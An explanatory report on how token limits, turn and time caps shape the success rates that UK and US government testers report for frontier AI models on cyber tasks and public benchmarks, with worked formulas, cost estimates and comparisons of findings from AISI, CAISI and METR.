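# Token limits and success rates in government tests of AI capability

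## What is a token limit, what is a success rate, and which governments test AI models?

A token limit is the number of tokens an AI model may use on one attempt at a task before the tester stops it. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. A success rate is the share of attempts, or of tasks, that meet the tester's definition of success. Governments use these rates to judge what the most capable AI models can do, especially in cybersecurity. The best-known government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A model often scores higher on the same tasks when testers raise the token limit, so the reported success rate depends partly on the limit they set.

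### One attempt at a task

A common test is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle in which a string of characters, the flag, is hidden in a computer system. The tester gives the model a description of the puzzle, a computer it can run commands on, and a token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* revisits earlier measurements that used a limit of 2.5 million tokens, or nearly two million words, though testers differ in which tokens they count.

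A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command in response. Each round is a turn, and a hard puzzle can take hundreds of turns, many spent on ideas that fail or on rechecking assumptions. If the model submits a flag, the scaffold compares it with the right answer and records a pass if they match. If the model gives up or runs out of tokens before finding the flag, the scaffold records a fail. The whole run is one attempt, and the next attempt starts with no memory of it.

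Besides limiting tokens, testers also cap the number of turns, the time or the money spent, as AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains. Caps keep tests affordable and make results easier to compare. AISI did that work with Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. AISI counted tokens, while Irregular counted turns.

A long attempt can also fill the model's context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at one time. This window is much smaller than the largest token limits that testers now set. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces earlier parts of the attempt with a summary so the model can continue. Without compaction, an attempt may end when the window is full, with much of its token limit unused. But a summary can omit a detail that the model needs many turns later, so a poor scaffold can make a good model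 fail. AISI used a compaction tool when it raised its limits, and acknowledged that it could not say precisely how much of a result came from the scaffold and how much from the model.

Each capture-the-flag task tests one or a few skills. To test longer work, testers build a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which the model must complete a long chain of steps. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. AISI has since built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models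 had solved it.

A model's output varies by chance, so a single pass or fail is weak evidence of what it can do. Testers therefore run several attempts at each of many tasks and report a success rate. This may be the share of attempts that passed or the share of tasks that the model solved at least once, and the two can differ widely. Careful testers also state how uncertain the rate is. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a joint test by the UK and US bodies of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives success rates with 95% confidence intervals. Such an interval is a range around the measured rate, and it narrows as the number of attempts grows. It accounts for chance variation at the token limit the tester chose, but not for how the results might change at a higher limit.

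### Two meanings of "not solved"

A model can fail a task because it can't do it or because the tester stopped it too soon. For example, no model that AISI tested completed the range The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. If AISI had tested every model at 2.5 million tokens, even the models that completed the range at higher limits would have seemed unable to do it.

Running more attempts at the same token limit does not settle which meaning applies, because repeats average out luck but all stop at the same point. A lucky attempt may find a short route, but there seems to be a minimum number of tokens that each task needs. When AISI looked only at the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, the number of tokens still rose with the time a skilled human would need. AISI reads this as a sign that the work itself, and not just wasteful use of tokens, sets a minimum.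 It has checked this pattern only in cybersecurity and software engineering, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

An attempt that ran out of tokens was not necessarily about to succeed. The model may have made a fatal error long before, or used its last million tokens on an approach that could not work. AISI expects attempts like these to use many of the additional tokens once limits become very high. If most failed attempts ended at the limit, a tester has reason to investigate further, but can't conclude from this alone that a higher limit would have led to more successes.

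A single published percentage doesn't show whether a higher token limit would have raised the success rate. A success curve, which plots the success rate against the number of tokens used so far, helps show this. If the curve flattens well before the limit, the last stretch of tokens added almost no successes, and the remaining failures are fair evidence that the model, in that scaffold, could not do those tasks. If the curve is still climbing when the tester stops, the reported rate is a lower bound.

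The error also falls mostly on longer tasks. They need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first, while short tasks still get a full attempt. A tight limit therefore lowers a model's average by removing successes on the hardest tasks, which a government asking about serious cyberattacks would most want to examine.

### The UK and US testers

AISI is a research organisation that the UK government set up in November 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It has over 100 technical staff and what it calls "priority access to top models", often before release, and it has tested some of them with their cyber safeguards switched off. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to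 demand this access and depends on the goodwill of the companies. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had by then declined twice within a month to submit a model. AISI's findings go to UK policymakers, allied governments and the developers. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read a parliamentary committee passages from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

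The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce. It began as the AI Safety Institute and later became CAISI, the name on most of its published tests. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The new name matches a September 2026 executive order, described in Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of AI. Companies take part voluntarily here too. In May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that built on earlier partnerships and allow testing in classified settings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements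 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The center's results go to other parts of the federal government. Under the mandate set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it works with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. The mandate also covers the systems of "adversary" countries, and the center has assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it, so a tester needs no agreement with the developer.

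Other governments have followed, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten more countries, including France and Japan. They also note that several of these institutes, along with independent evaluators in the US and elsewhere, run their tests on Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. Sharing software makes it easier to repeat another tester's work, but each tester still has to choose a token limit. The official rules for such choices are not always public. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* the following month.

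### Why the limit began to matter

For some years, testers could mostly ignore the risk that a token limit would hide what a model could do. According to AISI, many older models soon stopped benefiting from extra tokens because they lost track of what they had already done, recovered badly from failed steps and planned poorly over long stretches. Raising the limit mostly made the test more expensive. A modest limit was enough to show nearly everything such a model could do, so "not solved" usually meant that the model could not solve the task.

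AISI dates the change to about November 2025. AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during that month on part of their private collections of cyber tasks, with token limits far above the usual ones. The newer models kept solving more tasks as the limit rose, including some that no model had solved before, and they solved some of the hardest only late in very long attempts. The older models also improved, but by less, so the change was less sharp than talk of a plateau suggests. AISI warned that it had run too few attempts to measure the true success rates precisely, though enough to show that they rose with the limit.

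At first, it was unclear how far this held outside cybersecurity. AISI pointed to results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which suggested that some software tasks might not show the same steady gains. AISI's later paper *More compute, more capability* found similar gains in software engineering, mathematics and academic questions. It found none on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, where every model levelled off within its usual limit. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes. That seems plausible, and it would explain why the earliest and clearest signs of these gains came from cybersecurity, where an attempt at a puzzle clearly works or fails.

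Developers and governments base decisions about safeguards and release partly on whether a model has reached a threshold of dangerous capability, and a success rate is often part of the evidence. In a hypothetical example from AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time at 50 million. An official who saw only the lower figure could reasonably conclude that the model was far below the threshold. But people outside the test can use more than 2 million tokens, and more of them can afford to as the price per token falls.

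Testers can't avoid this problem by always setting an enormous limit, because measuring a success rate reliably takes many tasks and repeated attempts, and long attempts make each of those more expensive. AISI instead asks evaluators to publish the limits they used, in tokens, turns, time or money, so that readers can tell whether a low success rate reflects a weak model or a tight limit. Some organisations already did so when AISI made the request, but the practice was uneven.

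## What token limits do government testers set, and what do they count?

AISI stops a model after 2.5 million to 100 million tokens, depending on the test. CAISI sets limits of 500,000 and one million weighted tokens, a unit in which text that the model rereads counts for very little. An agent rereads its own history on every turn, so a limit of one million weighted tokens can allow tens of millions of tokens by AISI's count.

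### The published limits

AISI has two token limits for capture-the-flag tasks, both given in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens on the two easier levels and up to 50 million on the two harder levels, which AISI calls practitioner and expert. AISI had adopted the higher limit in its work with Irregular, to catch successes that come late in a long attempt.

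AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two reasons for keeping the low limit. First, new models then face the same conditions as old ones. Second, without the limit the best models solve nearly every task in the suite, and AISI can no longer estimate their time horizons. (A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability.) For those estimates, AISI applies a limit of 2.5 million tokens to the whole suite, including six tasks that it thinks would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI acknowledges that this limit is relatively low and that the estimates therefore understate what the newest models can do.

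On cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, though not for every model. In the Mythos Preview evaluation, three of the newest models each had ten attempts at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, AISI ran 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, and it stopped two much older models at 10 million. The results for several models rest on fewer attempts at the high limits, where each attempt costs most. When the UK and US bodies jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, NIST called 100 million the "standard" limit for The Last Ones. AISI has since run some of the latest models on its capture-the-flag tasks with more than 100 million tokens.

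AISI researchers have also tried high limits outside cybersecurity. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five public benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro (fixing real programs) and TerminalBench (command-line tasks) test software work. The other three are FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench. The limits ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on task complexity.

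*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) gives CAISI's current limits. The limit is one million weighted tokens for CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks, and for PortBench, where the model rewrites a program in a different programming language. The limit is 500,000 weighted tokens for SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 489 real software problems. For ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting known software flaws, CAISI limits the number of messages the model may write. CAISI had set the same three weighted-token limits two months earlier for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. In that evaluation, CAISI (2026) explained that it controlled the limits and the scaffold so that results would be comparable.

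| Tester | Test | Limit per attempt | Unit | Attempts per task | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Capture-the-flag tasks: easier levels, and the whole suite for time horizons | 2.5 million | Total tokens | 10 for older models, 5 from GPT-5 onwards | Results stay comparable over time, and time horizons stay measurable |
| AISI | Capture-the-flag tasks: harder levels | 50 million | Total tokens | 5 | To catch late successes |
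| AISI | The Last Ones | 100 million (10 million for the oldest models) | Total tokens | 10 for the newest models, 5 for some older ones | Not stated |
| AISI and CAISI | The Last Ones, with Kimi K3 | 100 million | Tokens | 10 | Standard limit for this range |
| McFadyen and colleagues | SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | Total tokens | 10 | Size of the tasks |
| McFadyen and colleagues | TerminalBench, FrontierMath, HealthBench | 10 million | Total tokens | 10 | Size of the tasks |
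| McFadyen and colleagues | Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | Total tokens | 10 | Size of the tasks |
| CAISI | PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond | 1 million | Weighted tokens | Not stated | Comparability |
| CAISI | SWE-Bench Verified | 500,000 | Weighted tokens | Not stated | Comparability |
| CAISI | ExploitBench | 300 | Messages from the model | Not stated | Not stated |

The ten attempts in the study by McFadyen and colleagues consist of two sets of five. The scaffold told the model whether each answer was right in one set but not in the other.

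CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers'. CAISI thinks the likely causes are differences in the token limit, the scaffold and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the task).

### Total tokens and weighted tokens

AISI's total includes all of the model's input, output and reasoning tokens. Reasoning is the working-out that a model writes before it answers or acts. The total excludes tokens from any second model that AISI uses to grade answers.

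Input tokens are by far the largest part of the count, because a language model keeps no memory between turns. The scaffold has to resend the task description and every earlier command and result for each new command. A line that the model first read on turn 3 counts again on every later turn until compaction removes it.

CAISI's unit discounts this rereading. The unit goes back to an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced in September 2025. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI gives the formula as:

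weighted tokens = output + (0.23 × unique input) + (0.02 × total input)

Unique input presumably means text counted once, when the model first reads it, and total input means everything the model reads, including repeats. New text counts as both, so it counts for 25% of its length the first time the model reads it and 2% each time after that. Text the model writes counts in full.

Suppose that an agent starts with a task description of 2,000 tokens. On each turn it writes 500 tokens, and the command it runs returns another 1,500. The scaffold adds both to the history, so the model reads 2,000 tokens on turn 1, 4,000 on turn 2 and 100,000 on turn 50. Over those 50 turns it reads 2.55 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new, and writes 25,000. In AISI's count it has used 2,575,000 tokens, and a limit of 2.5 million would have stopped it on that last turn. In CAISI's count it has used

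25,000 + (0.23 × 100,000) + (0.02 × 2,550,000) = 99,000 weighted tokens,

which is about a tenth of a one-million limit. (If CAISI leaves the model's own earlier output out of unique input, the figure is about 93,000.)

The total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. This agent had used about a quarter of its 2.5 million tokens by turn 25, and it used the rest in the next 25 turns. An agent that prints long files, or whose scaffold keeps every result in full, will use that many tokens in fewer turns.

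The ratio between the two units depends on how the model works. The table below compares this agent with an otherwise identical one that writes 5,000 tokens a turn. Both run without compaction until they pass 2.5 million total tokens.

| | 500 tokens written per turn | 5,000 tokens written per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on which the attempt passes 2.5 million total tokens | 50 | 28 |
| Output | 25,000 | 140,000 |
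| Unique input | 100,000 | 177,500 |
| Total input | 2,550,000 | 2,513,000 |
| AISI's count (total tokens) | 2,575,000 | 2,653,000 |
| CAISI's count (weighted tokens) | 99,000 | about 231,000 |

One weighted token corresponds to about 26 total tokens for the terser agent and about 11 for the wordier one. Under the formula, a limit of one million weighted tokens allows one million total tokens if the model only writes, and up to 50 million as the model approaches doing nothing but rereading.

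If its context window could hold a history of 400,000 tokens, the terser agent would pass CAISI's limit of one million weighted tokens on turn 201, after nearly 41 million total tokens. McFadyen and colleagues set compaction to start once the history passed 130,000 tokens. With that setting, the agent would reread less on each turn and would reach CAISI's limit at a little under 30 million total tokens. For an agent like this, CAISI's limit on capture-the-flag tasks allows far more total tokens than AISI's 2.5 million limit and somewhat fewer than its 50 million limit.

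### Limits on turns, time and reasoning

McFadyen and colleagues converted limits on turns and time into tokens to compare them with token limits. For each attempt in their own tests, they recorded how many total tokens the attempt had used when another tester's limit would have ended it. They averaged these figures for each model and took the median across models.

| Benchmark | Published limit | Approximate total tokens |
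|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 50 turns | 473,000 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 250 turns | 16 million |
| TerminalBench | 10 minutes | 1 million |
| TerminalBench | 3.3 hours | 7.3 million |

On SWE-Bench Pro, attempts with five times as many turns used about 34 times as many tokens, probably mostly because of rereading. At 250 turns, the average is 64,000 tokens per turn, far more than a model would normally write or newly read in one step. Raising the limit from 50 to 250 turns therefore allows a much larger attempt than the fivefold increase suggests.

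Time limits are harder to convert into tokens. How many tokens a model uses in an hour depends on how fast its servers respond and how long its programs take to run, so the same time limit could allow the same model more or fewer tokens on a different day. The 7.3 million figure is also high for TerminalBench, where each task has its own time limit and the median is only 15 minutes. The researchers' survey of earlier tests lists a maximum of two hours for the original set-up, not 3.3.

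They give the usual published limit for Humanity's Last Exam as 64,000 tokens, but describe these as total tokens in some places and output tokens in others. Output is probably right, because the appendix that explains where the limits come from uses output tokens, as did the exam's creators when they set their own limit. But the creators' limit was 8,192, and none of the earlier tests of the exam in the survey has a limit of 64,000, so the number is uncertain too. The distinction between total and output tokens matters more in this study, where models could answer repeatedly and reread what they had written, than for a single answer, where it hardly matters because the exam gives models no tools and the only input is a short question.

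Unlike these limits, a limit on reasoning per call caps how many tokens a model may use to reason before each move, but not how many moves it may make. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, the level at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks. These tokens also counted towards the total for the attempt, so a model that used its full allowance every time would get fewer moves.

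An attempt can also end before it reaches a token limit. In the same study, a second model checked for repetition, and the scaffold ended the attempt when three answers in a row meant the same thing. When models got no feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of attempts ended this way and 2% reached the limit of 5 million tokens. On TerminalBench, about a third of the attempts without feedback ran out of tokens. Under this stopping rule, the token limit therefore mattered much more on TerminalBench than on the exam.

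CAISI fixes the weighted-token limit for an attempt but leaves several smaller limits to the developer. When it ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers, it used the developers' recommended settings for:

- context length, the size of the context window;
- the maximum number of tokens per call;
- maximum thinking, which governs how much the model reasons;
- whether the model's earlier reasoning stays in its history;
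- temperature and top-p, which control how much chance enters into its choice of words;
- the system prompt.

Most of these settings affect how quickly a model uses up its limit. If earlier reasoning stays in the history, for example, the model processes it again on every later turn. The same limit may not be equally generous to every model. For science and mathematics questions, which need only an answer, CAISI gives no weighted-token limit, so the developer's settings are the only limits it reports. Those settings can also affect scores. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

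Outside government, many testers publish no limits. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources on these benchmarks, including research papers, developers' reports and leaderboards, and found no token limit in 42, no time limit in 47 and no turn limit in 57. More than half also omitted the number of attempts per task. Some of these gaps are harmless, since a tester who sets a 15-minute time limit may not need a token limit as well. But without any of these figures, readers can't convert a result to a common scale.

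### What one attempt costs

With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive. Many attempts presumably ended well before the limit, when the model found the flag or gave up. But $60 for 50 million tokens would still be $1.20 per million, well below what developers usually charge for a large model's output.

Rereading makes such long attempts affordable because developers charge less for input that their servers have recently processed and stored, known as cached input. For GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, CAISI lists prices of $4.50 per million output tokens, $0.75 per million tokens of new input and $0.075 per million tokens of cached input. At those prices, the 50-turn attempt described earlier would cost about 37 cents, assuming the cached price applied to everything the model reread, compared with $11.59 if all 2,575,000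 tokens were output.

CAISI's weights follow much the same pattern as these prices, so its limit works roughly like a spending limit. If all rereading is billed at the cached price, an attempt with GPT-5.4 mini that used one million weighted tokens could cost at most $4.50. The match is looser for models with other price lists. DeepSeek, for example, charges half as much for new input as for output, while CAISI's formula gives new input a quarter of the weight of output.

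A turn limit is a weaker guide to cost than a token limit. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns in its part of the work with AISI. Its average cost per attempt was under $1 for easier puzzles, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 for a few of the hardest. Part of this spread must come from easy puzzles ending sooner, but a long turn also costs more than a short one.

The larger expense comes from repeated attempts. According to McFadyen and colleagues, AISI's capture-the-flag suite has 71 tasks with five attempts at each, or 355 attempts per model. If AISI's average of $10 per attempt applied to the whole suite, testing one model at 50 million tokens would cost about $3,550.

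## How much does measured success rise when the token limit is raised?

On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, each doubling of the token limit adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, up to at least 50 million tokens per attempt. On other tests, raising the limit beyond its usual level adds about 12 points for difficult mathematics problems and academic questions, about one point for command-line tasks, and almost nothing for a set of real software problems or for questions about health.

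### Reading a success curve

A tester can learn what many different limits would have shown from a single set of attempts, by running them all at a high limit and noting when each one succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues build their success curves this way. For attempt i, let sᵢ be the final score (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), and let κᵢ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. At a limit of t tokens, the attempt counts as

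Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The success curve is the average over all N attempts:

S(t) = (S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + Sₙ(t)) / N

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a puzzle, each with a limit of 50 million tokens. It finds the flag in three attempts, after 1 million, 4 million and 30 million tokens. In the fourth, it gives up after 12 million. The fifth is still running at 50 million, so the scaffold stops it.

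| Limit (t) | Successes so far | S(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 million | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 1 million to just under 4 million | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 4 million to just under 30 million | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 30 million to 50 million | 3 of 5 | 60% |

A tester would have reported a success rate of 20% with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 60% with a limit of 50 million. The curve shows no difference between the two failures, but only the fifth attempt could have succeeded with more tokens, so the success rate for these five attempts could not have exceeded 80% at any limit.

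To decide whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compare the success rate at the full limit with the rate at half of it:

g = (S(limit) − S(limit / 2)) / log₁₀(2)

Dividing the gain from the last doubling by log₁₀(2), which is about 0.3, gives g, the gain that a tenfold increase in tokens would bring at the same pace. In the example, the rate rises from 40% at 25 million tokens to 60% at 50 million, so g is about 66 points. They treat a curve as having reached a plateau if g is below 1 percentage point, which means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

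A single late success produced that large figure, because each of the five attempts is worth 20 points. More attempts make the test steadier but also very strict. In AISI's capture-the-flag suite, each model gets 355 attempts. One success in the second half of the token limit would put g at 0.9, and two would put it at 1.9, so a model can count as still improving when its curve is almost flat. The researchers call the threshold a descriptive convention.

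### Gains on cyber tasks

In March 2026, AISI published a study it had done with Irregular, using limits of 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns. Recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical tests allowed. They solved a further 8% or so of AISI's tasks when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That is about six tasks if the share refers to AISI's full suite of 71, and fewer if it refers to the part used in this study. The latest models that AISI has tested scored even higher with more than 100 million tokens.

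In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on longer tasks. They used two cyber ranges: The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no plateau. Getting this improvement took no particular technical skill.

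The 59% is almost certainly a proportional gain. A rise of 59 percentage points would be about 19 steps of The Last Ones, and the best attempt completed only 22. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens, so if the 59% refers to that model, its average rose to between 15 and 16. Newer models also did better at the same limit. GPT-4o, from August 2024, averaged only 1.7 steps at 10 million tokens. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and none got past three. No model finished either range, so the gains in this study are in partial progress.

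McFadyen and colleagues applied their plateau test to AISI's cyber results, which came partly from the same experiments. All ten models they examined on the capture-the-flag suite were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The two that had levelled off were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the range. "No plateau" is a fair description of the models as a group, but not of every model. Small differences can also change the result for a single model. With five attempts per model, one additional step in one attempt after 50 million tokens is enough for a model to count as still improving.

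### What a steady gain per doubling costs

AISI and Folkerts et al. both found that performance, S, rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, t: S(t) ≈ a + b × log₂(t), where b is the gain from each doubling of tokens.

The gain per doubling stays the same, but each doubling takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before. For example, AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 percentage points. To gain another 25 points, the tester would have to multiply the limit by 25 again, to 1.25 billion tokens. AISI's most expensive attempts at its 50 million limit cost just under $60. At that price per token, an attempt that used 1.25 billion would cost nearly $1,500.

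Average token use rises more slowly than the limit, because an attempt stops when the model succeeds or ends the attempt itself. In the example with five attempts, doubling the limit from 25 million to 50 million tokens raises total use from 67 million to 97 million, an increase of 45%. On harder tasks, more attempts reach the limit, so token use comes closer to doubling.

Such a line must eventually flatten, since no success rate can exceed 100%. AISI suggests that it stays straight for so long because each higher limit brings another group of tasks within range. It roughly estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. If a test contains similar numbers of tasks at each of these scales, each doubling of the limit will make about the same number of additional tasks solvable. The steepness of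 the curve therefore depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model, and any capable model's success rate will level off early on a test made up only of short tasks.

### Gains past the usual limits on public benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens outside cybersecurity. They ran three successive Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three successive OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five public benchmarks. Together with the cyber results, the study covers seven benchmarks and 12 models. For each public benchmark, they compared the success rate at the highest limit in common use with the rate at their own limit.

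| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | about 1 |
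| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | about 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the limit was raised, so that gains from different increases can be compared. On this scale, TerminalBench and FrontierMath gained at similar rates. TerminalBench gained 1.3 points when the researchers raised the limit by about 40%, and FrontierMath gained 11.7 points when they raised it tenfold. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens.

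On HealthBench, raising the token limit more than 600-fold had almost no effect on measured success, and every model had levelled off within the usual limit. The exact multiple is uncertain because the usual limit may count only output tokens, as it may for Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model levelled off before 64,000 tokens, though most did so before 5 million.

The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, so an average gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two more solved problems per model. On both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the ± figures are almost as large as the gains. These figures presumably show the spread across models, which would mean that some models gained far more than 12 points and others hardly anything. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving.

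### Why the figures for software disagree

*More compute, more capability*, which AISI published in July 2026, reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the software benchmarks TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The post draws on research that found gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points on those benchmarks.

The figures cover different parts of the same curves. AISI's post starts at 1 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues start at 7.3 million on TerminalBench and at 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, which is above the post's range. Both results can be right if success rates rise steeply over the first few million tokens and more slowly after that.

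AISI does not say whether the 25% gain is in percentage points or proportional. The six models averaged about 66% on the two benchmarks at the study's full limits, so they would have started from about 42% if the gain is in percentage points and about 53% if it is proportional. Either way, a tester misses far more by stopping at 1 million tokens than at 7 million.

Which figure matters more depends on where ordinary tests stop. On TerminalBench, McFadyen and colleagues measured a gain of 1.3 points beyond the longest time limit, 3.3 hours. But the median task allows only 15 minutes, so most attempts stop much nearer to 1 million tokens than to 7.3 million, and an ordinary run probably understates success by a good deal more than 1.3 points. Tests on SWE-Bench Pro probably also understate success by more than the study measured when testers use the limit set by the benchmark's creators, 50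 turns or about 473,000 tokens, because the study based its comparison on 250 turns.

### METR's evidence of plateaus

METR, whose tasks are mostly in software engineering, has also seen gains fade after several million tokens. In November 2025 it gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest limit METR had used. METR plotted the model's time horizon against the number of tokens used, counting every unfinished attempt as a failure. The additional tokens helped, but only modestly beyond 5 million. METR concluded that the models it had plotted were unlikely to benefit from a higher limit.

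METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports a more direct test. METR had tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, with a limit of 8 million tokens. The curve had not clearly flattened by the end, so METR repeated the measurement with a limit of 32 million tokens. In the preliminary results, the time horizon barely changed.

That outcome casts doubt on the usual reading of a success curve, that a line still climbing at the limit means more tokens would bring more successes. One possible reason is that METR's scaffold told the model how many tokens it had left. A model told that it is running out may submit whatever answer it has, and some of those answers will be right. The curve then jumps just before the limit, wherever the tester has set it. METR saw such jumps in the November data for some models, which had received a reminder to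 submit when their tokens were nearly gone. The early part of such a curve may also understate what the model would have scored under a lower limit, because it would have submitted its answers sooner.

METR's findings fit the results on SWE-Bench Pro better than those on AISI's cyber tasks. They concern Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which both came out in November 2025, the month when, according to AISI, there was a change in how well models use additional tokens. Later models may not level off at the same point, and METR does not assume that they will. After each round of tests, it checks whether the model had enough tokens, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

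A curve may also be flat because the models stopped early, rather than because further work would have been useless. On SWE-Bench Pro, when the scaffold told models whether their answers were right, 69% of attempts succeeded, 31% ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and only 0.3% ran out of tokens. Raising the limit above 30 million could therefore have changed almost none of the outcomes, even if a model that kept trying new approaches would have solved more tasks. On TerminalBench, 13% of attempts under the same conditions ran out of tokens, so a higher limit could have made more difference.

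*Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by METR staff on the Substack joelbkr, gives a similar example from 2026. PostTrainBench allows an agent ten hours to improve a language model by further training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer attempts tended to score higher. The post also describes RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended machine learning research problems. The score from a single long attempt typically levels off, but scores keep rising when the tester runs more attempts and keeps the best.

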